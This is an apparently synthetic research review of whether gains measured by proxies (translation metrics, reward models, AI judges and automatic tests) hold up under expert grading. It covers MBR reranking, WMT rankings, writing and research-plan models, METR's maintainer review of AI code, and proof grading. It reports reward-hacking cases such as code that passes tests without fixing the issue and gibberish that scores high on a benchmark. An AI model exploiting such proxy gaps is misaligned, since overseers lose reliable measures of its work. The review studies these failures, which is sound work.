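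A faster grading method can let a team grade more outputs for the same money. For the main results of the translation study *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) paid nine professional translators to mark individual errors. For some secondary experiments, they had three translators rate each segment from 0 to 6, which was cheaper and quicker. A team measuring how quality changes with optimization could use quick ratings at every level of optimization and detailed grading at only two. It should not switch methods partway along the curve, because the change in grading could look like a change in quality.

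## When a proxy picks the best of many outputs, do experts see the gain?

Experts saw a gain in some studies but not in others, although automatic scores rose in almost all of them. Most of the evidence comes from machine translation, where professional translators have long graded the results of best-of-n and similar methods that use a translation metric as the proxy reward. A study with professional writers adds evidence from a field where quality is harder to define.

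### How a metric chooses a translation

A translation model can produce many translations of one sentence. The simplest way to get one is greedy decoding, in which the model adds the most probable next token at every step. Beam search is slightly more thorough because it extends several partial translations at once (often four) and returns the most probable result. Both are natural baselines because they take little compute and involve no metric.

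Quality-estimation (QE) reranking is best-of-n with a learned metric as the proxy. A QE metric scores each translation against the source sentence, without a human translation for comparison.

Other metrics do need a human reference, which doesn't exist when a system translates a new text. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding gets around this by using the candidates as references for one another. Candidate *h* gets the score

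score(*h*) = (1/n) × Σ u(*h*, *y*),

where u(*h*, *y*) is the metric's score for *h* with *y* as the reference, and the sum runs over all n candidates *y*. The candidate with the highest average wins. If 90 of 100 candidates put a meeting on Thursday and ten put it on Tuesday, a Thursday candidate will usually win. MBR therefore tends to reject isolated mistakes but keeps those that most candidates share. It also needs n² metric scores instead of n, or a million per sentence at n = 1,000.

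The earlier KL formula gives an upper bound for both methods, because no rule for choosing among n draws can produce a larger KL divergence than best-of-n does. The bound is 3.9 nats at n = 128 and 5.9 nats at n = 1,000.

Translators often grade the results with Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a manual procedure. They mark every error in a text and assign it a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. In the version that Freitag and colleagues used, a major error adds 5 points, a minor error 1 point and a minor punctuation error 0.1. A sentence with one major mistranslation, two minor grammar errors and a misplaced comma gets 7.1 points, and lower is better. MQM counts accuracy and fluency errors separately, so it can show whether a proxy improves accuracy at the expense of fluency, or the reverse.

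### A gain and a loss from the same samples

Freitag and colleagues drew 1,000 translations of each sentence in a set of news articles from their own 375-million-parameter translation model. They used MBR with several metrics to choose among them and compared the results with beam search. Nine professional translators graded the translations, four for English–German and five for German–English.

| MQM error points per sentence | English–German | German–English |
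|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.03 | 0.35 |
| MBR with BLEU (word overlap) | 1.86 | 0.32 |
| MBR with YiSi (similarity of word meanings) | 2.45 | 0.31 |
| MBR with BLEURT, version 0.1 | 1.57 | 0.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT, version 0.2 | 1.66 | 0.27 |
| Human translation | 0.39 | 0.45 |

Choosing translations by BLEURT, a neural metric trained on human ratings, removed roughly a fifth of the error points in English–German, a statistically significant gain. With BLEURT 0.2, major errors from terms that didn't suit the context fell from 151 to 98, and major omissions fell from 18 to 7. In German–English, where beam search already made few errors, the gain wasn't significant.

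The translators confirmed that quality had improved, but by less than the BLEURT scores suggested. For English–German, BLEURT version 0.2 scored its selected translations at 79.0 on average and a professional human translation at 75.6, even though the translators assigned the selected translations more than four times as many error points.

QE reranking of the same English–German samples made the translations worse. On the simpler scale from 0 to 6, professional translators gave beam search 4.47 and MBR with BLEURT 4.67. They gave 4.05 to the translations chosen by the 2020 version of COMET-QE, a leading QE metric at the time, and 3.44 to those chosen by the 2021 version. Some of these had crucial errors or were unrelated to the source sentence. Freitag and colleagues suggest that MBR avoids such translations because they differ from the other candidates, whereas reranking relies on the QE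 metric alone.

In this case, a second metric, the first version of BLEURT, would have revealed the failure. The beam search translations scored 26.8 on it, while the two sets of reranked translations scored 10.2 and −12.4.

### A later test with a stronger model

Three years later, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, repeated the comparison with a large language model, Gemini 1.0 Pro. They drew 128 translations per segment and used greedy decoding as the baseline. The human evaluation covered 400 segments in each of six language pairs: Chinese–English, and English into German, Hindi, Malayalam, Hausa and Swahili. One rater marked MQM errors in all the translations of a given segment, so a strict rater couldn't put one method at a disadvantage. But this design doesn't measure how well raters agree, and the main text doesn't state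 their qualifications.

Selecting outputs by a single metric did not generally beat greedy decoding. In four cases it was significantly worse, including MBR with MetricX in Chinese–English and reranking with MetricX's QE version in English–Malayalam. The automatic scores nevertheless improved. Averaged over all the languages tested, MBR with MetricX unsurprisingly cut MetricX's own error score from 1.58 to 0.66, but it also raised the scores from other neural metrics, from 82.3 to 85.5 on XCOMET-XXL and from 76.8 to 79.0 on CometKiwi23-XXL.

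Reranking with MetricX-QE is an even clearer case. Raters considered the translations it selected worse than greedy ones, yet six other neural metrics scored them higher. Kovacs and colleagues found that a metric can still be unfair when it wasn't used for the selection, contrary to what researchers had assumed. A synthetic gold reward model could have the same problem.

Scores on metrics that count matching words or characters did fall. Average chrF, for example, dropped from 57.2 for greedy decoding to 50.3 for MBR with MetricX. But such a drop doesn't reliably mean the translations are worse. In the 2021 study, BLEU fell from 34.3 to 25.4 for the English–German translations chosen by BLEURT 0.2, even though the translators preferred them.

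Combining several metrics worked better. Each metric ranked the 128 candidates, and the system returned the one with the best average rank. The most successful ensemble used the metrics whose licences permit commercial use, including several that only count overlap. It significantly beat greedy decoding overall and had the best human scores in every language pair except English–Hindi.

The earlier model of regressional Goodhart shows why an ensemble could help. Suppose quality has variance 1, each metric adds an independent error with variance 1, and all metrics share a further error with variance 0.2. With one metric, 1/2.2, or 45%, of the apparent gain is real. Averaging five metrics reduces the variance of their independent errors to 0.2, so 1/1.4, or 71%, is real. Adding more metrics can't raise the share above 83%, because averaging doesn't reduce the shared error.

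One of the paper's examples shows that different metrics make different errors. A Chinese customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the source sentence says that the seller hasn't sent it yet but can send it in the afternoon. MBR with MetricX or XCOMET-XXL selected a translation saying the seller doesn't "have it in stock yet", which received a 10-point accuracy penalty. CometKiwi23-XXL and COMET22 scored that translation below the greedy one, and the ensemble selected a clumsier but accurate version.

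The overlap metrics may also have helped by discouraging unusual outputs, much as a penalty on atypical responses did in the mathematics experiment of Yu and colleagues. In the 2021 study, MBR with BLEU chose translations about as probable under the model as those from beam search, whereas MBR with BLEURT chose much less probable ones. This explanation remains a guess, because an otherwise identical ensemble without overlap metrics did better in some domains and worse in others.

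### Why the two studies disagree

Kovacs and colleagues think the main reason is that translation models have improved. In 2021, selection could remove much awkward wording. By 2024, greedy decoding already produced fluent text, and raters scored it above the professional reference translations in all six language pairs. Selection could then add little fluency, but it still reduced accuracy, as in the Chinese–English user reviews.

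| Error points, Chinese–English user reviews | Greedy decoding | MBR with MetricX | Best ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.23 | 2.36 | 1.35 |
| Fluency | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Other (style, terminology, local conventions) | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Total | 2.28 | 2.93 | 2.06 |

MBR with MetricX more than halved the fluency errors but nearly doubled the accuracy errors. Someone who read only the English would probably have noticed only the better fluency, so it matters here that graders can read both languages.

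MBR with MetricX also doesn't use the source sentence. If many of the 128 candidates contain the same fluent but made-up content, they raise one another's scores. That may well explain the lost accuracy, but not why the studies disagree, because BLEURT doesn't use the source either.

The 2021 results only partly fit the explanation based on better models. The gain was clear in English–German, where beam search made many errors, and uncertain in German–English, where it made few. But when Freitag and colleagues repeated the English–German test with a weaker model of 93 million parameters, MBR with BLEURT lowered the translators' rating from 4.31 to 3.55, while the BLEURT score rose slightly. Choosing among many outputs may not help when the model is too weak to produce enough good candidates or so strong that there is little left to improve.

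The two studies used different metrics, sampling methods and graders, any of which could have contributed to their different results. Heavier optimization doesn't explain the difference, because the 2021 study, which found the gain, used 1,000 samples and the 2024 study used only 128. Subject matter doesn't explain it either, because the 2021 gain was on news, while in the 2024 study MBR with MetricX raised the error score on English–German news from 1.95 to 3.47, although that increase wasn't statistically significant.

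Neither study had people grade a single random sample, the n = 1 control described earlier. Greedy decoding and beam search avoid improbable words, so their translations are usually better than a random sample. Selecting from 128 samples could therefore give a much better translation than one random sample and still only match greedy decoding. For a developer, greedy decoding is the right comparison because it takes very little compute. But a result below greedy decoding doesn't show that quality has passed its peak.

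### WMT25: rankings before and after human grading

The annual WMT evaluation allows a broader comparison because its organizers publish an automatic ranking first and a human one later. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their automatic ranking, AutoRank, might favour systems that use MBR or QE reranking. AutoRank averages two AI judges and three learned metrics. The organizers hoped this mixture would limit the bias, but noted that learned metrics tend to agree with one another and that some teams may have optimized against the AI judges as well.

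*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports the human results. For most languages, annotators used Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which they marked errors and then scored each passage from 0 to 100. For English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese, they used MQM. The annotators ranged from professional translators to paid crowdworkers and students. The table covers five of the language pairs graded by professional translators or linguists. It gives each system's position by AutoRank, then its position by human score, among the 18 systems that people graded. Tied systems share the higher position.

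| System | English–Chinese | English–Japanese | English–Estonian | English–Korean | Japanese–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algharb | 4 → 1 | 7 → 2 | 6 → 4 | 6 → 9 | 5 → 2 |
| Wenyiil | 2 → 4 | 5 → 4 | 3 → 2 | 5 → 7 | 6 → 6 |
| Yolu | 6 → 14 | 13 → 17 | 5 → 7 | 14 → 17 | 14 → 15 |
| Laniqo | 15 → 18 | 18 → 18 | 8 → 13 | 16 → 18 | 16 → 18 |
| In2x | – | 2 → 12 | – | – | 2 → 10 |
| Claude 4 | 12 → 3 | 12 → 8 | 14 → 9 | 8 → 4 | 10 → 3 |

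The first five systems all used MBR. The organizers ran Claude 4 themselves with a plain prompt at temperature zero, which amounts to greedy decoding. Claude 4 rose in all five language pairs. Yolu fell in all five, Laniqo fell in four and stayed last in the fifth, and In2x dropped from second place to the middle in both of its pairs.

Algharb used both MBR and QE, yet it rose from the automatic to the human ranking in four of the five language pairs and came first in English–Chinese. Systems that rerank can therefore produce excellent translations, and AutoRank doesn't overrate all of them. The comparison can't isolate the effect of reranking, because the teams used different models and training methods, and nobody graded any of these systems without reranking. Small changes in rank mean little, since neighbouring systems often didn't differ significantly. Shy-hunyuan-MT, which came first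 in almost every automatic ranking, also fell, but its developers had trained it against metrics, so its case belongs in the discussion of training.

The individual English–Czech scores show how much metrics can disagree about a reranked system. Laniqo scored 0.608 on XCOMET-XL, compared with 0.574 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and was also slightly ahead on CometKiwi-XL. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, Laniqo scored 69.9 and Gemini 91.5, close to the human scores of 66.1 and 88.7. An AI judge of a different kind from the metrics was therefore a useful check here.

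No part of AutoRank detected a severe failure in English–Egyptian Arabic translation. Wenyiil had the second-best automatic rank, yet the annotators gave it an average of 1.4 out of 100. GPT-4.1's own translations had a much worse automatic rank and got 77.0. Kocmi and colleagues note that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, which probably explains most of the difference. The prompt for the AI judges named the target language, but they still gave Wenyiil 73 and 79.

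### WMT26: fluent text in the wrong language

The same kind of failure appeared in 2026 with newer models. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (*In the Blind*, 2026) wanted to build substitute reference translations for WMT26, where many language pairs had no human references. They used seven models with various prompts to produce up to 26 candidates for each of 3,277 documents, then used QE metrics to choose among them.

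Their first selector combined the rankings of MetricX-24 and CometKiwi-XL. A language-identification program flagged 154 of its choices as being in the wrong language, nine of them mistakenly. Of the 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, 54 were in another language, almost always Russian. Of the 198 meant to be in Belarusian, 63 were in Ukrainian or Russian. These translations were fluent, and some had the best metric scores of all the candidates for their document.

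Averaging metrics didn't prevent this, because both metrics missed the same error. Comparing the top three candidates with one another, a form of MBR, reduced the number of flagged documents only to 87, because when several candidates are in Russian, they raise one another's scores. Kanojia and colleagues then subtracted a penalty from the score of any candidate that the program identified as being in the wrong language. This brought the count to zero and hardly changed the average MetricX score.

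The penalty removed an error the researchers knew how to detect, but human grading showed that the metric still chose some poor translations. They had entered its selections in WMT26 as an ordinary system, so annotators graded them alongside the rest. Translations chosen from GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro scored within two ESA points of the strongest systems, but those chosen from an open model specialized in translation fell 14 to 17 points short, and 24 points short on transcripts of speech.

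Harder documents don't explain the difference, because Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also in WMT26, scored 82.8 and 82.5 on the two groups of documents. Two specialized models, TranslateGemma and HY-MT, produced 1,368 (42%) of the selected translations. Always taking Gemini's translation would probably have given better results than using the metric to choose.

A test on the WMT25 human scores suggests why. All three of the team's metrics could distinguish usable translations from broken ones, and they agreed closely with one another when the pool contained both. But on pairs of translations, each metric agreed with the human preference only 56–58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Among the best translations of each passage, the correlation with human scores was 0.50 for MetricX and only 0.07 for CometKiwi. These metrics can help discard bad outputs, but once most candidates are good,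 the metrics' errors largely determine which one is selected.

The best-of-n candidates came from models of very different quality rather than from a single policy. A metric that overrates one model's style can do more harm in such a pool than among samples from one model.

### Writers and the best of 20 edits

Selection worked better in a study of prose. Chakrabarty and colleagues started with 100 drafts by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, covering literary fiction, non-fiction and product marketing. For each draft, a model trained on professional editors' changes produced 20 edited versions, and a reward model for writing quality scored them. Nine professional writers then ranked each draft, a random edit of it and its highest-scoring edit.

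The average ranks were 1.58 for the highest-scoring edit, 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the first draft, where 1 is best. The highest-scoring edit ranked first in all three genres and for both models. If ties were rare, its average rank means it won about 71% of its comparisons with the other two versions. With 100 sets and three graders per set, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points under the assumptions used earlier, so chance is unlikely to explain the result.

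The comparison with a random edit separates the effect of selection from the effect of editing, which the translation studies couldn't do. It probably understates the effect of selection, because the researchers picked the random edit only from those that scored at least as high as the original draft.

The writers also agreed with the reward model more often when its scores were further apart. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring of two versions 55% of the time when the scores differed by at most 0.5 points on a 10-point scale, and 80% of the time when they differed by more than 3 points. Chakrabarty and colleagues call the model well calibrated on this basis. This is a looser use of the term than the earlier one, because the results show that larger score differences are more reliable but don't compare the writers' choices with predicted probabilities.

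In another test, the team took passages that experts had improved and applied the experts' edits one at a time. Each edit raised the median score by 0.2. The reward model therefore gives real improvements higher scores, but the test doesn't show whether a policy could raise the score without improving the writing.

The training data may be the main reason for the success. The reward model learned from about 1,000 AI-written passages, each paired with a version edited by trained writers, and from quality scores for both. The graders came from the mailing lists of leading American creative-writing programmes, so they probably shared much of the editors' taste. This is an advantage for a team that wants to please such experts, but it also means that the result can't be extended to reward models trained on labels from the general public.

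Results from a benchmark in the same study suggest that the difference matters. The benchmark contains 4,729 judgments of which of two texts is better written, mostly by experts. The team's reward model agreed with 74% of them. Skywork, a general-purpose reward model, agreed with 60.5%, even though it scored 93% on RewardBench. On the part labelled by ordinary users, the team's model agreed with only 51% of the judgments, no better than chance. Those labels may be noisy, or experts and ordinary readers may want different things from a text. Nobody has reported how professional writers would rank the edit that a model like Skywork picks as the best of 20.

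### The missing values of n

None of these studies had experts grade several values of n. The writers saw the best of 20, Kovacs and colleagues' raters saw selections from 128 candidates, and the translators in 2021 saw selections from 1,000. These results don't form a single curve, because the policy, proxy and baseline all differed between studies. The writing study shows that selection at n = 20 helped, but not at what n the writers' preference would have peaked.

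Freitag and colleagues varied the number of candidates but scored the results only with BLEURT. By that measure, MBR with 8 English–German candidates already beat beam search, and the trend suggested further gains beyond 1,000. BLEURT also rated the selected translations above a far more accurate human translation, so its scores can't show at what number of candidates translators would have rated the output highest. The team published its candidate lists and the human ratings, so translators could still grade selections from smaller subsets of the same 1,000 samples.

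## When a model is trained on a proxy, do experts see the gain?

Experts preferred the trained model in most of the studies described here, but they saw only finished models or a checkpoint the researchers had already chosen. A proxy gain "transfers" if experts also prefer the trained model's outputs to those of the model before training. Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n can, which leaves more room for overoptimization. Researchers need expert grades for several checkpoints to learn whether the gain keeps transferring as training continues.

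The research-plan study by Goel and colleagues comes closest to answering both questions, because its experts graded several criteria separately and the team tracked a stronger AI judge's scores throughout training.

### Training a model to write research plans

The team built its training data from 6,872 papers accepted at two leading machine learning conferences. An AI model extracted a research goal from each paper, along with a rubric of ten items that a good plan should satisfy. One goal was to design a method for improving the documentation that language models read when using software tools. Some of its rubric items repeated constraints from the goal, such as that the method must be fully automatic. Others added requirements the goal didn't mention, such as a rule for deciding when to stop revising a document.

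The policy, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, was given only the goal. The proxy was a frozen copy of the same model that also received the rubric and a reference solution, which made grading a plan easier than writing one. For each rubric item, the proxy checked the relevant part of the plan against seven guidelines, including specificity, cost-efficiency and the absence of overlooked flaws. An item counted only if the proxy found no violation, and the reward was the share of items that counted.

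In early experiments the plans grew much longer during training. Longer plans touch on more rubric items, and AI judges tend to favour length. The team therefore subtracted 1 from the reward of any plan over 750 words. It did not use a KL penalty, which would have discouraged the policy from moving away from the starting model. In a test with a smaller policy, adding a KL penalty had cut the share of rubric items satisfied from 29.7% to 23.3%, as marked by the stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.

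### What the experts preferred

The 25 experts ranged from graduate students to senior practitioners. They compared pairs of plans, one from the starting model and one from step 100 of training. For each pair, they scored overall usefulness from 1 to 10 and chose the better plan on five criteria.

| Question | Share favouring the trained model |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness to an average graduate student | 70.0% |
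| Meets the requirements of the goal | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better research outcomes | 73.4% |
| Soundness of the investigation | 72.5% |
| Clarity about what to do | 43.7% |
| Feasibility, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

The average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89. A score of 8 meant that the plan was clear, had only minor mistakes and could mostly be followed with some further human insight. The main text doesn't say whether the experts knew which model had written which plan.

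The 95% interval for the experts' overall preference is 5.3 points either way, about what 300 independent votes would give. Three experts judged each pair, and the true interval would be wider if their votes were correlated, but the votes look close to independent. All three experts agreed on only 33 of the 100 goals, 31 for the trained model and 2 against it. If each vote had independently had a 70% chance of favouring the trained model, they would have agreed in its favour on about 34 goals and against it on about 3. Tied scores may hide some agreement, but the experts seem to have agreed on little beyond the general preference. Their grades are therefore good evidence that the trained model writes better plans on average, but weak evidence about any particular plan.

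By the same calculation, the loss in feasibility is far too large to be due to chance, while the loss in clarity is only just too large. This is a real case of the pattern in the invented medical example, where the overall grade rises while one criterion gets worse.

The frozen copy used as the proxy missed the problem, rating the plans as increasingly cost-efficient during training while Claude rated them as less so. The experts' judgment of feasibility matches Claude's. Goel and colleagues argue that scientists can strike out unnecessary steps. An experienced scientist probably could, but the average graduate student mentioned in the experts' instructions might not know which steps are unnecessary.

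It is harder to say whether the experts saw as large a gain as the automatic graders. When the experts marked the rubric items themselves, the share they judged satisfied rose from 73.8% to 79.8%, a relative gain of 8%. Scores from a jury of three AI models showed relative gains of 10–15% for the team's trained models across three subject areas. These results aren't directly comparable, because the experts gave credit whenever a plan addressed an item, even imperfectly, while the jury also looked for flaws.

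### Why step 100 leaves the overoptimized region untested

Claude's score began to diverge from the frozen copy's at about step 120, and the team kept the checkpoint from step 100. From about step 140, the copy's marks for specificity kept rising but Claude's no longer rose with them. Plans from late in training contained more unnecessary detail, which the team suspects inflated the copy's scores.

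The result supports early stopping as a practical method, because experts preferred the stronger judge's chosen checkpoint to the starting model. It doesn't show that stopping early produced better plans than training longer would have, because no expert saw plans from a later checkpoint.

Both models the experts compared come from before the divergence, when the weak and strong judges still broadly agreed. The experts might have stopped seeing improvement at about the same point as Claude, or they might have valued some of the detail that Claude marked down. Only expert grades from after step 120 could show whether a split between two AI judges is a reliable warning that experts will soon stop seeing gains.

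The right stopping point also varies. The team trained a second model on goals from medical papers and, using the same validation method, stopped it at step 140. Only AI judges graded that model's plans, so whether medical researchers would prefer them is unknown.

### Code that passes its tests

Automatic tests are a different kind of proxy, used in software to check whether a change to the code works. In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared such tests with the verdicts of maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a shared codebase. The problems came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues in open-source projects. An AI agent writes a change to the code, and the benchmark runs the tests on it.

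METR recruited four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 changes by five AI models from 2024 and 2025, and decided whether they would merge each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. METR didn't tell them who had written each change, although some may have guessed from the style or recognised an old change.

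The human-written changes are a baseline for how strict and variable the reviewers are. All of these changes pass the tests, but the maintainers would have merged only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a merge rate of 34% becomes 50%. On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. These figures imply that about 58% of the AI-written changes passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%.

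The adjusted gap depends heavily on those 47 human-written changes. METR reports a standard error of 2.7 points, but this leaves out the uncertainty in the baseline. With so few changes, the true baseline could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. The gap also differed by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. The pytest gap may be larger because the project's tests miss more, or because the one person who reviewed all its changes was stricter.

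Some of the rejected changes passed the tests without properly fixing the issue, or broke other code. Others worked, but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The tests don't measure readability, so a policy trained only to pass them would have no incentive to write readable code. METR asked maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favored the AI models. However, each agent had only one attempt, which put the models at a disadvantage because human developers usually revise their work after review. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code.

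METR used tests as the proxy, and these fail differently from a learned reward model. A learned model can extrapolate badly to unusual outputs, while a test misses whatever its author didn't think to check. METR also didn't vary the amount of optimization, since its five models come from different training runs rather than checkpoints of a single run. The study therefore shows a proxy gap but not an overoptimization curve.

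METR's data don't establish whether more optimization against the tests widens the gap between test scores and merge rates. Adjusted merge rates improved by 9.6 points a year less than test scores, which is consistent with newer models exploiting the tests more. But the standard error is 5.5 points, and the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR includes only models that were the best available at their release. Even a precise trend wouldn't isolate the effect of optimization, because the models differ in other ways too. To measure that effect, a team would have to train one policy on the tests and have maintainers review code from its checkpoints. The size of the gap may also have changed, because the newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old and coding agents have improved a great deal since.

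### Two writing models

In *Writer-R1*, Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026) report the closest match between a gain measured automatically and one judged by experts. They trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to write texts such as reports, advertisements and fiction. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote a rubric for each request. They first fine-tuned the smaller models on Qwen3-32B's best responses to 15,000 requests, then used reinforcement learning on about 4,000 more, with Qwen3-32B scoring each response against the request's rubric.

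Four experts independently graded anonymized responses from the finished models and the starting models. They used the criteria and scale of WritingBench, a public benchmark with its own AI judge.

| | WritingBench's judge | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, before → after | 0.681 → 0.863 | 0.546 → 0.708 |
| 8 billion parameters, before → after | 0.713 → 0.871 | 0.592 → 0.741 |

The experts gave lower scores throughout, but the gains they measured were 89% and 94% as large as the judge's. Some of that agreement may be luck. Zhao and colleagues also had four other AI models grade the writers, and the paper lists detailed scores for three of them. Across those three, the smaller writer's gain ranged from 0.119 to 0.199, so the size of the gain depends a good deal on the grader. The account of the expert grading leaves out the experts' qualifications and the number of responses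 they graded. Without that number, readers can't calculate a margin of error.

Reinforcement learning also produced only part of this gain. According to WritingBench's judge, fine-tuning alone raised the smaller writer's score from 0.681 to 0.816, and reinforcement learning added the last 0.047, about a quarter of the total. The finished writers also received a rubric for each request from a small separate model before they started writing. Such rubrics can help even without training. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, raised its score from 0.796 to 0.864 by using them to revise its drafts. The experts didn't grade the fine-tuned writers before reinforcement learning, so even if they saw a large gain overall, little of it may have come from reinforcement learning, the stage that optimized the proxy.

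*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) isolates the reinforcement learning stage by comparing Writing-R1, which is unrelated to Writer-R1, with the fine-tuned model it was trained from. On 166 requests, human graders found the trained model better 47 times, equal 106 times and worse 13 times. That is a win rate of 60% if ties count as half, and chance can't plausibly explain the split of 47 to 13. But the paper's description of this test doesn't specify who the graders were or whether they knew which model had written which text. The result is evidence that people saw a gain, but those people may not have been experts.

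The training reward could not have shown this gain. An AI judge compared each response with another drawn at random from the same group, and the policy received +1 if the response won and −1 otherwise. The comparison responses improve along with the policy, so the average reward does not show whether quality is rising. The team tracked progress with a separate reward model trained on preferences for its own test requests, and Writing-R1's score on that model rose from 3.31 to 3.93.

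In a different run from the same paper, Jia and colleagues trained a base model, without fine-tuning it first, against an ordinary reward model that gives each response a single number. The trained model's responses began turning into gibberish early in training and became largely unreadable. It still scored 8.87 out of 10 on WritingBench, the highest of any model in the comparison. On the team's separate reward model it scored 2.83, against 3.84 for Writing-Zero, which started from the same base model but learned from the comparative judge.

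The researchers noticed the gibberish themselves and did no formal grading, though recognising gibberish doesn't take an expert. Their observation matters because Zhao and colleagues used the same benchmark, WritingBench, for their main results. A model can score high on WritingBench even when the quality of its writing has completely collapsed, so the experts' grades are much better evidence for Writer-R1 than its benchmark scores.

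The failed run also used the more accurate of the two reward models. On pairs of creative texts, the ordinary reward model agreed with human preferences 64.7% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the comparative judge. The two runs used different training algorithms, so the reward model may not be the only reason for the failure. The starting model seems to matter as well. Training the fine-tuned model with the ordinary reward model instead produced a result nearly as good as Writing-R1. Graders preferred Writing-R1 to it 28 times to 18, with 120 ties, and a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 18% of the time.

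### Proofs that look right

Mathematical proofs should suit expert grading, because a specialist can often say exactly where a proof fails. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to prove olympiad problems. They fine-tuned it on 7,500 proofs by a much larger model, then used reinforcement learning with an AI judge that marked each proof from 0 to 7 against a grading scheme for that problem.

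The final evaluation used a stronger judge, Gemini 3 Pro. Its scores showed almost no benefit from reinforcement learning on one set of proof problems (39.5% to 40.0%) and a clear benefit on another (33.3% to 44.9%). On a third set, whose problems have a final answer that can be checked, accuracy rose from 57.5% to 67.5%. This is good evidence of real improvement, because the style of a solution doesn't affect whether its final answer is correct.

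One experienced member of the team then graded proofs of 14 problems and looked for signs that the model was exploiting the judge. The grading was not blind, since the evaluator's comments refer to the judge's verdicts. For one long geometry proof, the evaluator accepted the judge's mark because the argument was so complex. The evaluator and the judge agreed on most problems, and where they differed, the judge usually gave the higher mark.

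The largest disagreement concerned a geometry problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini gave full marks to a proof by a version of the model that makes and refines many attempts, but the evaluator gave it zero. The proof used one letter for two quantities, contained a wrong formula and skipped long stretches of algebra.

Qu and colleagues don't regard this as deliberate reward hacking, because other models tried similar calculations on the same problem. But overoptimization doesn't require intent. If a judge tends to overlook errors in long calculations, training will favour long calculations. The evaluator observed that QED-Nano strongly prefers heavy computation in geometry. It isn't clear whether reinforcement learning caused this, because the evaluator never graded the fine-tuned model on its own.

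QED-Nano compares more favourably with the original starting model. The evaluator found that the starting model's proofs often contained circular reasoning or other obvious flaws, while QED-Nano's were explicit and easy to follow. But on one number-theory problem, the starting model earned 7 points, while QED-Nano got stuck repeating the same equation and earned none.

### Medicine and translation

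Physicians can help train a model without grading the trained model. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked with 111 physicians to improve a proxy. For each of 7,034 pairs of answers to medical questions, three physicians independently chose the better answer. An AI model then drafted a rubric, and physicians revised it until two approved.

A small model's score on HealthBench-Hard rose from 5.2% to 22.9% after training against the rubrics physicians had revised. Training against the unrevised drafts raised it to 21.2%, so the revisions added little on this test, though they added four points on the full HealthBench. AI judges produced all the scores in the paper's main results, including these, so the scores don't show whether physicians would prefer the trained model's answers.

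The physicians' choices suggest that asking them would be worthwhile. They matched the original users' preferences only 60–64% of the time. All three physicians agreed on 55.2% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest, so two physicians agreed about 70% of the time on average. Physicians thus disagree with users somewhat more than with each other, and a proxy trained on users' labels would learn some preferences that physicians don't share.

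In translation, the metrics evidently overrated Shy-hunyuan-MT, the WMT25 system trained on metrics, relative to its rivals. The annotators didn't grade the same model without that training, so their grades don't show whether it made the translations worse.

### The studies compared

The table groups the results by whether graders confirmed the automatic gain. It includes one result from AlpacaFarm, described earlier, whose graders were crowdworkers rather than experts, because it is a clear case of a measured gain that people didn't see.

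| Study | Who graded | What they compared | Blinding | Automatic gain and graders' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Transfer** | | | | |
| Zhao and colleagues | Four experts | Finished and starting models | Yes | Judge: +0.182 and +0.158. Experts: +0.162 and +0.149 |
| Jia and colleagues, Writing-R1 | People of unstated background | Finished model and its fine-tuned starting point | Not stated | Reward model: 3.31 → 3.93. Graders: 47 better, 106 equal, 13 worse |
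| **Partial transfer** | | | | |
| Goel and colleagues | 25 machine learning experts | Step 100 and starting model | Not stated in main text | Proxy still rising. Experts: 70.0% prefer the trained model overall, 36.4% on feasibility |
| Qu and colleagues | One team member | Finished model, starting model and two others | No | Judge: 20.4% → 40.0% on one proof set. Evaluator: clearer proofs, but some marks too generous |
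| **No transfer** | | | | |
| Jia and colleagues, ordinary reward model | The researchers, informally | Outputs during training | No | WritingBench: 6.89 → 8.87. Researchers: largely unreadable |
| Dubois and colleagues, noisy simulated labels | Crowdworkers | Trained and starting policies | – | Simulated judges: 36.7% → 46.8%. Crowdworkers: 44% → 43% |
| **Transfer not tested** | | | | |
| METR | Four maintainers | Code by five separate models | Authors hidden | Merge rate 24 points below test score, after adjustment |
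| Lyu and colleagues | AI judges | Trained and starting models | – | HealthBench-Hard: 5.2% → 22.9%. No expert verdict in the main results |

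## Can stronger AI judges or expert-written criteria replace expert grading?

Stronger AI judges can show that a weaker judge is giving undeserved credit, and they are sometimes good enough for deciding when to stop training. They can't yet serve as the gold standard, because they may share the proxy's errors and no list of criteria covers everything an expert might object to.

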